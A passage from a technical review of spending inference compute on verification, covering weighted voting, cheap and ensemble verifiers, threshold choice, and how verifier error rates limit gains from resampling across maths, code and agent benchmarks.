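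Every model in these experiments checked its own answers or those of its near-copy, so the results are little evidence of how a stronger verifier would do. Agrawal and colleagues used a stronger verifier, but only on problems where four sampled answers disagreed. On grade-school maths, checking took 4,008 tokens per checked problem, but only about a quarter of problems needed it, so the average across all problems was 1,038 tokens. The fourth sample had added 0.6 to 1.4 points to majority voting on the three benchmarks, so four more samples would probably not have matched the verifier's gains of 3.5 to 5.9 points, though Agrawal and colleagues didn't run majority voting with eight samples.

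### Cheap verifiers that output only a score

Another way to save compute is to use a verifier with a very small λ. From the figures given earlier, λ is about 0.02 for the small discriminative verifier that Montgomery and colleagues trained and about 1.5 for Heimdall, the generative one. The difference in time is even larger. On one GPU, generating 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds. The discriminative verifier scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check all 32 twice.

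The small verifier wasn't good enough alone because it tended to give a few wrong answers very high scores, and best-of-N submits the highest-scoring answer. Montgomery and colleagues combined its scores with majority voting in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If $42 appears four times with scores of 0.2 and $34 appears twice with scores of 0.9, then $34 wins by 1.8 to 0.8. Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers.

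The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

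The combined methods beat majority voting on all four sets using 2% more compute. The margins are small, and on AIME they are less than one problem in each year's set. But a developer risks little by trying these methods if a suitable verifier already exists.

Montgomery and colleagues compared the small verifier with Heimdall at equal total cost on AIME 2025. The solution counts in the table are estimates based on the average costs they report, with Heimdall checking each solution twice.

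| Total operations | Solutions with the small verifier | Solutions with Heimdall | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^15 | About 8 | About 2 | Small verifier, by 6.1 points |
| 1 × 10^16 | About 16 | About 4 | Small verifier, by 2.5 points |
| 2.2 × 10^16 | About 35 | About 9 | Roughly equal |

Heimdall was more accurate than the small verifier above 2.2 × 10^16 operations, or 22.5 minutes on one GPU. The small verifier does better at low budgets mainly because it leaves enough compute to write more solutions. The paper's headline figure, a 15.3-point lead for the small verifier, is an extreme case. It applies at a budget of 13.8 minutes, which by the published timings is just enough for Heimdall to check one solution twice, so it has no other solutions to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

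On some tasks, even a generative check takes little compute. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web repeatedly. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the open model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer but only 18 to check one, so λ was about 0.24. Going from 8 answers to 32 took about 560 more calls and raised majority-voting accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%. Checking the original 8 answers took about 100 calls, and weighted voting then reached 45%.

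The advantage was smaller on easier questions. On GAIA, a less demanding benchmark for AI assistants, GLM-4.5 needed 17.4 calls to find an answer and 10.6 to check one. The model K2 needed almost the same number for each, at 6.2 and 5.8. The accuracy results come from 100 BrowseComp questions, so a difference of four or five points is uncertain, but K2 showed the same pattern on those questions. A developer can measure λ on a few dozen problems before deciding how to split a budget.

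### Combining many weak verifiers

Developers can also spend compute on different verifiers instead of repeating one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open reward models and prompted judges in a system called Weaver. Plain averaging treats them all as equally reliable, but the accuracy of the answers they selected differed by up to 37.5 points. Weaver estimates how reliable each verifier is and weights it accordingly:

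1. It converts every verifier's scores into accept or reject and drops verifiers that carry too little information.
2. It uses correct labels for about 1% of the problems to estimate *p*, the overall share of correct answers.
3. It estimates each verifier's TPR and FPR from how often the verifiers agree with each other.
4. It combines the verdicts on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct, and submits the answer with the highest probability.

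The third step needs no further labels because of an assumption: once it is known whether an answer is correct, one verifier's verdict gives no information about another's. Verifiers A and B then both accept an answer with probability

*p* × TPR_A × TPR_B + (1 − *p*) × FPR_A × FPR_B.

The data show how often each verifier accepts an answer and how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer. With three or more verifiers, these frequencies give enough equations to solve for the unknown rates.

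A made-up example shows the effect of the weights. Verifier A has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Two other verifiers accept most answers, each with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.7. Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and A rejects it while the other two accept it. A simple vote would accept the answer by two to one. The weighted estimate gives it only a 16% chance of being correct, because acceptance by either lenient verifier is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

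Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks: MATH, GPQA and two sets of exam questions. Average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% |
| Best single reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the leaderboard's top ten | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| At least one of the 100 answers correct | 91.9% |

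Weaver was 15.0 points ahead of the single verifier and 18.6 points ahead of plain averaging. The plain average used only ten reward models, while Weaver could use all 33 verifiers. When both methods combined the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Much of the 18.6-point gap therefore probably comes from better verifiers in Weaver's pool rather than from its weights.

The assumption behind the third step is also doubtful, since verifiers often make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw diminishing returns as they added verifiers, which they attributed to shared errors on hard questions. A further refinement fits separate weights for easy and hard questions. It groups questions by the share of their answers that are correct, which a user without an answer key couldn't observe directly.

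Running the verifiers on 100 answers takes about 35 times as much compute as writing them. To avoid this, the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. On GPQA, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used to write the answers. This is another case of a very small verifier working well after training on one generator's answers. It was trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a different kind of question. A developer also has to run the full set of verifiers once to create the training data.

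### Sending only uncertain cases to a strong verifier

A weak verifier often scores most answers with high confidence and a few with low confidence. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a system should rely on the weak verifier's score and when it should use a strong check, such as a human review or a real-world test. The system can accept each answer, reject it, or defer to the strong verifier and follow its verdict.

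Suppose the low-compute score *w* is calibrated, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct. Suppose also that using a strong check carries a penalty of 1, accepting a wrong answer a penalty of 10, and rejecting a correct one a penalty of 5. The expected penalty is then 10 × (1 − *w*) for accepting and 5 × *w* for rejecting. Accepting has the lowest expected penalty when *w* is above 0.9, rejecting does when *w* is below 0.2, and deferring to the strong check does in between. Kiyani and colleagues proved that for any calibrated score and any such penalties, some policy with two thresholds is optimal.

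Besides being calibrated, a useful score must be sharp, which means it is often close to 0 or 1. If 60% of all answers are correct, a verifier that always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but with the costs above, every case would still go to the strong verifier.

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so the researchers also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It sends the strong verifier every case between the thresholds, along with a small random sample of the cases outside them, where mistakes would otherwise go undetected. If the goal is to accept at most 5% of wrong answers unchecked, the upper threshold rises by 0.95 of a step each time the strong verifier identifies a wrong answer that scored above it, and falls by 0.05 of a step each time it identifies one that scored below. These movements cancel out when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. A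 similar rule controls how many correct answers the system rejects.

The resulting limits on both error rates hold, up to a margin that shrinks over time, even if the weak verifier is bad or the questions change, though a bad weak verifier means the algorithm needs more strong checks. In tests on maths problems and step-by-step puzzles, the algorithm came close to the accuracy of using the strong verifier every time, with far fewer strong checks. However, it treats the strong verifier as always right, so it does not catch the generator's subtler mistakes if that verifier accepts them.

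A system that needs only one answer per problem can reserve a larger verifier for the most promising candidates. *CoBa* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that scores all 16 candidates, followed by a 14-billion-parameter verifier that examines only those that rank highest on that score and on how common their answer is. This uses no further compute on candidates that have little chance of being chosen, but the larger verifier never checks a correct answer that the small judge ranks low.

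### Finer scores for agents' work

Majority voting doesn't work for most agent tasks, because two software patches are almost never identical. Developers usually ask a judge to rate each attempt on a short scale instead, but many attempts tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 20-level scale and averages all the ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives 60% to a rating of 18 and 40% to a rating of 15, the attempt scores 16.8 rather than the usual 18.

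In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the same two attempts to speed up a database query, one correct and one incorrect, in 100 separate trials. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and rated the two equally 88 times. With the averaged 20-level rating, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. If a coin toss settled each tie, the whole-number ratings would pick the correct attempt about 56 times, so the improvement is from about 56 to 77.

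Three kinds of extra verification effort each improved accuracy slightly across 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Accuracy here means how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. Finer scores raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing returns from repetition. Splitting "is this correct?" into separate questions about the requirements, the output and signs of errors gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of those questions.

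By choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5, the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three tasks on an 89-task benchmark. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. The improvement is notable because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5. But each comparison of two attempts used 24 evaluations, and the main results don't show what the same compute would have achieved if used in other ways.

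### Checking hard proofs error by error

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), introduces OSVerify, the two-part proof-checking procedure mentioned earlier. They designed it for research problems, where few candidate proofs are valid and a person must read every proof the verifier accepts. The aim is to reject as many flawed proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting at most a small share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

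Taking more votes on a whole proof gives a more precise estimate of how often the verifier would reject it. But if the verifier rejects a valid proof and a flawed one equally often, no number of votes will separate them. With gpt-oss-120b, the benefit of extra votes soon levelled off.

OSVerify instead separates finding errors from judging them. A proposer reads the whole proof, splits it into two parts, splits those again, and lists possible errors in each passage. A validator then judges each proposed error separately, deciding 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Because one serious error invalidates a proof, the proof's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors.

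A lower FPR can greatly reduce how much a human reviewer has to read. Suppose one candidate Putnam proof in 100 is valid and the verifier accepts 95% of valid proofs. At the 61.6% FPR given earlier for plain voting, a mathematician would read about 65 proofs for each valid one found. At the 10.4% FPR of the trained version, the mathematician would read about 12.

OSVerify also beat voting on other proofs and with another model. It lowered the FPR from 30.8% to 15.3% with gpt-oss-120b on *Hard2Verify*, and from 57.4% to 40.0% with gpt-5-mini on the research-level proofs. On the research-level proofs, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b rejected more flawed proofs than voting at every token budget tested, so extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain. The rates are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for testing.

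They also ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. The test shows that OSVerify can find errors earlier checks missed, but it doesn't measure how many errors OSVerify itself missed.

### Where extra checks raise accuracy

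On easy problems, majority voting is usually right already, and when it is, a verifier can only match it or make the result worse. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separated problems where the most common answer was correct from those where it was wrong. On 331 grade-school problems where it was correct, voting succeeded 99.7% of the time and a trained verifier 92.7%. The verifier's advantage came from the problems where the most common answer was wrong. A user can't know in advance which problems those are, but disagreement among the samples is a useful sign.

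Singhi and colleagues likewise found that their fine-tuned verifier helped more on the hardest of MATH's five levels than on the easiest, with relative gains of up to 30% over majority voting. Relative gains look larger when the starting accuracy is low. An improvement from 40% to 52% is a 30% relative gain, while one from 90% to 100% is only 11%.

A verifier that uses tools shows the same trend in percentage points. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to check each solution twice, once forwards from the problem and once backwards from the answer, and to run Python code where useful. The table compares the trained verifier with the original model when each chooses among the same 128 answers. Gaokao is China's university entrance exam.

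| Problems | Original model | Trained verifier with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 92.2% | 93.3% | 1.1 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 51.9% | 57.4% | 5.5 |
| MATH | 72.4% | 79.0% | 6.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 16.6 |

The AIME gain is five problems out of 30, but only two when there were 32 answers to choose from. Each check used about 3.3 times as many tokens and took about 2.7 times as long as one by the original model. The comparison doesn't include running the original model three times per answer, which would have used about the same amount of compute. Tools explain only part of the gain, because a version without them was already much better than the original model.

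Extra verification helps less when problems are too hard for the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver beat majority voting by 24.7 points on GPQA, the hardest for the generator of their four main benchmarks, and by 10 to 16 points on the others. But on AIMO 2024, a much harder set of maths problems, Weaver performed poorly because few of the answers were correct. OSVerify reduced the number of flawed proofs left for review by about half on competition problems, but by only about a third on research-level ones. Extra checks therefore help most on problems that the generator sometimes solves but usually gets wrong. On problems that it almost never solves, the compute is better used to generate more answers or run a stronger generator.

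## Deciding how many answers to sample and when to accept one

After choosing a generator and a verifier, a developer still has to decide how many answers to sample and how strict the verifier should be. If the verifier made no mistakes, success would equal coverage and more samples would always help. With a real verifier, success stops rising well before coverage does, and a short formula gives the level where it stops.

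### The chance of submitting a correct answer

Suppose the system samples N answers to a problem, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the chance of success under these rules, assuming the answers are sampled independently.

Let *p* be the generator's accuracy on the problem. The chance that an answer is correct and the verifier accepts it is *a* = TPR × *p*. The chance that the verifier accepts an answer at all is *s* = *a* + FPR × (1 − *p*). Picking at random among the accepted answers gives the same result as checking the answers in random order and submitting the first one that passes. The chance that at least one of N answers passes is 1 − (1 − *s*)^N, and an answer that passes is correct with probability *a*/*s*.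 So

success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

The first factor is the verifier's precision. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the success rate can't exceed the precision, no matter how many answers the generator writes.

The table compares two made-up generator-verifier pairs. In the first, the generator has an accuracy of 0.3 and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, as in the earlier example of 100 answers. That gives *a* = 0.27, *s* = 0.41 and a ceiling of 0.66. In the second, a stronger generator has an accuracy of 0.6, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.5 on its answers. That gives *a* = 0.57, *s* = 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.74.

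| Answers sampled | Weaker generator: success | Weaker generator: coverage | Stronger generator: success | Stronger generator: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.66 | Above 0.99 | 0.74 | Above 0.99 |

Sampling answers and checking them with a verifier raises the weaker generator's success rate from 0.30 to 0.66. The stronger generator gains only 0.14, nearly all of it within the first four answers. With a single answer, both systems do slightly worse than without a verifier, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to submit.

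That loss disappears if the system must always answer. If it submits one of the rejected answers at random when nothing passes, its chance of success rises by *p* × (1 − TPR) × (1 − *s*)^(N−1). At N = 1, the chance of success is then exactly *p*, since the system submits its only answer whatever the verdict. With four answers from the weaker generator, the increase is only 0.006, because the verifier rarely rejects all four and a rejected answer is right only about 5% of the time.

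A system that samples one answer at a time and stops at the first acceptance is as likely to succeed as one that always samples the full number, and it writes fewer answers. With a limit of 16 answers, the weaker generator in the table would write 2.4 on average. In simulations based on real competition-programming results, Iyengar found that stopping early succeeded as often as a fixed plan while using 5–25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on problems still unsolved raised success by 0.56 points. The drawback is a longer wait, because the system can't write all the answers at once.

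The formula applies to one problem. For a set of problems, a developer has to calculate success on each and average the results. Using pooled rates instead can greatly overstate the ceiling, as in the earlier example of one easy and one hard problem.

### The best threshold depends on the number of samples

If the verifier outputs a score, the developer can trade TPR against FPR by moving the acceptance threshold. The next table shows success for different numbers of samples, using made-up rates and a generator with an accuracy of 0.3.

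| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Ceiling | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Very strict | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The lenient threshold is best with one or four answers, the strict one with 16 and the very strict one with 64. A stricter threshold takes more samples to accept anything, but the answers it accepts are more often correct. A developer who set the threshold using four samples and later raised the number to 64 would stay at a success rate of 0.66 when 0.88 was possible. The fallback also matters more with a strict threshold. With four samples, submitting a random rejected answer when none passes would raise the very strict threshold's success rate from 0.22 to 0.41.

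Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that accuracy on a given problem depends only on the generator's accuracy and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. When the threshold is very strict, the ceiling is

*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + 1 − *p*),

where *r* is the ratio of TPR to FPR at that end of the curve. In the table, *r* is 0.2/0.01 = 20, which gives 0.90. If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer ever does, the ceiling is 1.

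Best-of-N approaches the same limit, because with many samples the winning score comes from the top of the range. Before that point, sampling until an answer passes is usually more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Dorner and colleagues proved this for concave ROC curves, where each loosening of the threshold lets in fewer additional correct answers per additional wrong one. Their experiments with Qwen3 models on grade-school and competition problems showed the same advantage, which disappeared as the number of samples grew.

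Accuracy with many samples provably can't be predicted from accuracy with few. With few samples, accuracy depends on how the verifier treats low-scoring answers, and with many it depends on how it treats the highest-scoring ones. On grade-school problems, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the generator wrote few answers, but their accuracy diverged as the number grew. A developer who plans to draw many samples therefore needs enough labelled answers to see how many of the top-scoring ones are wrong.

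### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ceiling to argue that no amount of sampling can make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The original tests for each task served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set as the grader. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

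Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker, and the relationship was close to linear. For several models, programs that passed these tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o even with an unlimited sampling budget.

In general, a weak generator stays behind if the strong generator's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weak one's precision. The weaker generator in the first table has a ceiling of 66%, so it can never match a model that is right 70% of the time, but it overtakes one that is right 60% of the time once it can write five answers. The argument therefore limits how much resampling can help, but still allows useful gains below the ceiling.

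The argument also assumes that the verifier accepts some wrong answers, that the verifier and its threshold stay fixed, and that the system chooses among accepted answers without further information. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs imposes no such ceiling, and success then depends on how often the generator finds a proof. Better tests, a stricter threshold or a useful ranking of the accepted answers would raise the ceiling. Because the ceiling depends on the particular generator and verifier, a developer has to measure it on the problems that matter to them.

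The comparison favours the weaker model because the stronger one, GPT-4o, has no verifier. In these experiments, correct programs always passed the original tests, because the researchers had removed the tasks where they didn't. Checking GPT-4o's programs as well could therefore only have helped it, provided it could try again after a rejection.

### When a wrong answer costs something

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice a wrong answer is often worse, because someone may act on it. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. Emadi shows that, when the rates are the same at every attempt, one more attempt is worthwhile only if

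TPR × *p* − *L* × FPR × (1 − *p*) − (cost of the attempt) > 0.

For the weaker generator in the first table, and ignoring the cost of computation, this is 0.27 − 0.14*L*, which is positive if *L* is below about 1.9. The condition doesn't depend on the number of earlier attempts, so the system should either keep sampling until an answer passes or not start at all.

High precision doesn't guarantee that answering is worthwhile. In one of Emadi's examples, the generator is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so about 82% of accepted answers are correct. But if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, each attempt has a net value of −0.02 on average, where a correct answer is worth 1, even ignoring computation.

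When Stroebl and colleagues applied such penalties to real HumanEval results, they found a different pattern, in which the best number of attempts was often above zero but small. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

This is because problems differ in difficulty. The paper's simplified model of Llama-3.1-8B treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an accuracy of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with an accuracy of 0.13. On both kinds of task, the tests pass every correct program (a TPR of 1) and a quarter of wrong ones (an FPR of 0.25). The table shows the results when the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one.

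| Attempt | Chance that a task still unsolved is hard | Average gain per task from allowing this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | +0.449 |
| 2 | 83% | +0.023 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.011 |

The first attempt produces an accepted program for most of the easy tasks. By the third, almost every task still without one is hard, and on hard tasks more wrong programs than correct ones pass the tests. The best limit is therefore two attempts. With these rates, any *L* between about 0.6 and 27 makes attempts worthwhile on easy tasks and harmful on hard ones, which is why the best limit falls between no attempts and unlimited attempts.

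If there is no penalty for wrong answers, raising the limit on attempts never lowers success under the rules above, though the gains shrink. The advice to make only a few attempts therefore depends on that penalty and on the mix of problems. The best limit also varied between models, for reasons Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts, while for the Code Llama models it rose slowly and the best limit was much higher.

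A wrong program that passes may also have flaws that a correctness test doesn't measure. When the researchers asked models to follow rules about names, comments and line lengths, the wrong programs that passed the original tests broke those rules more often than the correct programs did.

### Stronger generators and fixed thresholds

Papers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted answers that are wrong (one minus precision), which falls as generators get stronger. The other quantity is FPR, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It usually rises with generator strength, as Zhou and colleagues found for prompted judges.

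Iyengar measured the FPR of HumanEval's original tests on programs written by 17 generators. The FPR rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the generators by FPR gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ten generators on MBPP showed the same pattern. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, although they mainly report the other quantity.

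Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passes. At FPRs of 1.5% and 31% respectively, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes few mistakes even though each is far more likely to pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that, at a fixed FPR, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls as the generator's accuracy rises.

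Some of the rise on MBPP may come from faulty labels. The benchmark's maintainers removed 21 broken tasks, and Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 more because a bug made the larger test suite fail every program that had passed the original tests. Iyengar's set appears to include all of these tasks, since it has 399, the number before either removal. A correct program for one of them would count as a mistake that the tests missed, which would raise the FPR most for generators that write many correct programs. These tasks don't affect the HumanEval result.

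Iyengar found that when a verifier outputs a score, the choice of threshold can make it accept a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong answers. The study used scores from 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model than from the 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

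Suppose, for example, that a reward model with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 90% of a small generator's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A large generator's answers all score somewhat higher, perhaps because they are better written, so the model accepts 96% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 for the large generator could bring the rates back to 90% and 30%. In that case, the reward model distinguishes right from wrong equally well for both generators, and only the threshold needed to change.

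This explains why some verifiers look worse on a stronger generator. Developers can correct for it by resetting the threshold whenever the generator changes, using labelled answers from the new one. But the evidence covers only one pair of generators from one family on one benchmark, and it shows how many reward models shifted in each direction but not by how much. Threshold choice also can't explain the rise on HumanEval, because a fixed set of pass/fail tests has no threshold to adjust.

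A shift in scores may explain part of what Zhou and colleagues saw in prompted judges, since those judges also accepted more of the strong generators' correct answers. But it can't explain why the two code judges in Zhang's small test had much lower AUROCs on strong models' programs than on a weak model's, because adding the same amount to all of a generator's scores leaves AUROC unchanged. If that result holds up, those judges were worse at separating good programs from bad ones when strong models wrote them, and a new threshold wouldn't fix that.

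### When repeated votes help

A developer can also ask for several verdicts on each answer and accept it if most are favourable. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the TPR and FPR with one verdict, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the rates with a majority of *k* verdicts. For a given generator accuracy, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of FPR to TPR, and it falls as that ratio rises. Voting therefore lowers the ceiling when

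*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁,

that is, when it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones. A rise in the FPR isn't enough on its own to make voting harmful.

Voting makes the verdict a verifier gives most often on an answer more likely to be the final one. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers are convincing and pass a single check 75% of the time, while the other wrong answers pass 5% of the time. A single check therefore has an FPR of 0.47. With very many votes, all the convincing answers pass and almost none of the others do, so the FPR rises to 0.60. The effect on the ceiling depends on the correct answers, as the table shows for a generator with an accuracy of 0.4.

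| Correct answers | TPR, one vote | TPR, many votes | Ceiling, one vote | Ceiling, many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Each passes 60% of the time | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

In the first case, the verdicts on correct answers never vary, so voting doesn't change them and only increases the number of convincing mistakes that are accepted. In the second, voting leads to so many more correct answers being accepted that the ceiling rises even though the FPR also rises.

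Iyengar tested the condition using verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each vote came from a judge picked at random, so the results apply to a mixed panel, not to one judge asked repeatedly.

| Effect of nine votes instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling | 0.717 to 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
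| Change in success with 64 answers | About zero | +4.8 points |

On GPQA, some judges accepted wrong answers but usually most did not, so voting filtered those answers out. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so no majority vote could remove them. Voting lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but gains on the others balanced the losses, so the extra votes wasted computation more than they caused errors.

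Judges from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

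independent votes. With *r* at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against roughly 94% if the judges' errors had been independent, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

On two other sets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best judge. That comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because Kohli picked the best one using the same results. The tasks include many sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. A separate test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes, which suggests that ambiguous sentences aren't the only cause. Weighting the judges by their accuracy recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. For a developer,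 finding the best judge on a labelled sample may be a better use of money than adding judges.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

The best number of samples, threshold and number of votes all depend on rates that a developer can't know in advance. Iyengar's method, called SPLIT, estimates them from a small labelled sample, or pilot:

1. Collect problems like those the system will face, and have each candidate generator answer every problem several times. Iyengar mostly used 32 answers per problem.
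2. Label each answer as right or wrong, and record the verifier's verdicts or scores.
3. Estimate the generator's accuracy and the verifier's TPR and FPR for each problem. With few answers per problem these estimates are noisy, so SPLIT pulls them towards the pattern across all problems.
4. For every affordable combination of generator, number of samples, threshold and number of votes, calculate success on each problem and average the results.
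5. Pick the best combination and test it on problems that weren't in the pilot.

In tests on maths, science, programming and software-agent tasks, the plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because at the smallest budgets the system couldn't generate even one of its answers, while three answers from a smaller model reached 36%. An adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' rule for splitting a budget lost about as much for the same reason, though they had designed the original for a single generator.

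The software-agent test shows that a reasonable-looking verifier can lower the share of problems solved. One 32-billion-parameter agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per problem and no filter, the agent solved 32.5%. Submitting the patch only if the verifier gave it a probability of at least 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to submit.

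With a pilot, the planner chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, the same progression as in the made-up table of thresholds. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch, whatever its score, beat every fixed threshold tested, partly because it never leaves a problem unanswered. The margin was 4.4 points at 16 attempts. If a wrong patch is much worse than no patch, though, leaving some problems unanswered may be better.

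The planner did much better when it estimated the rates separately for each problem. The patch verifier was more lenient on easy problems, and a version of the planner that modelled this link fell only 0.33 points short of the best choice. A version without this link, which used one average TPR for all problems, fell 2.36 points short. On GPQA, taking nine votes with 64 answers gave a gain of 4.8 points. The planner forecast 10.0 when it pooled the judges' rates and 4.6 when it used each pilot problem's own rates.

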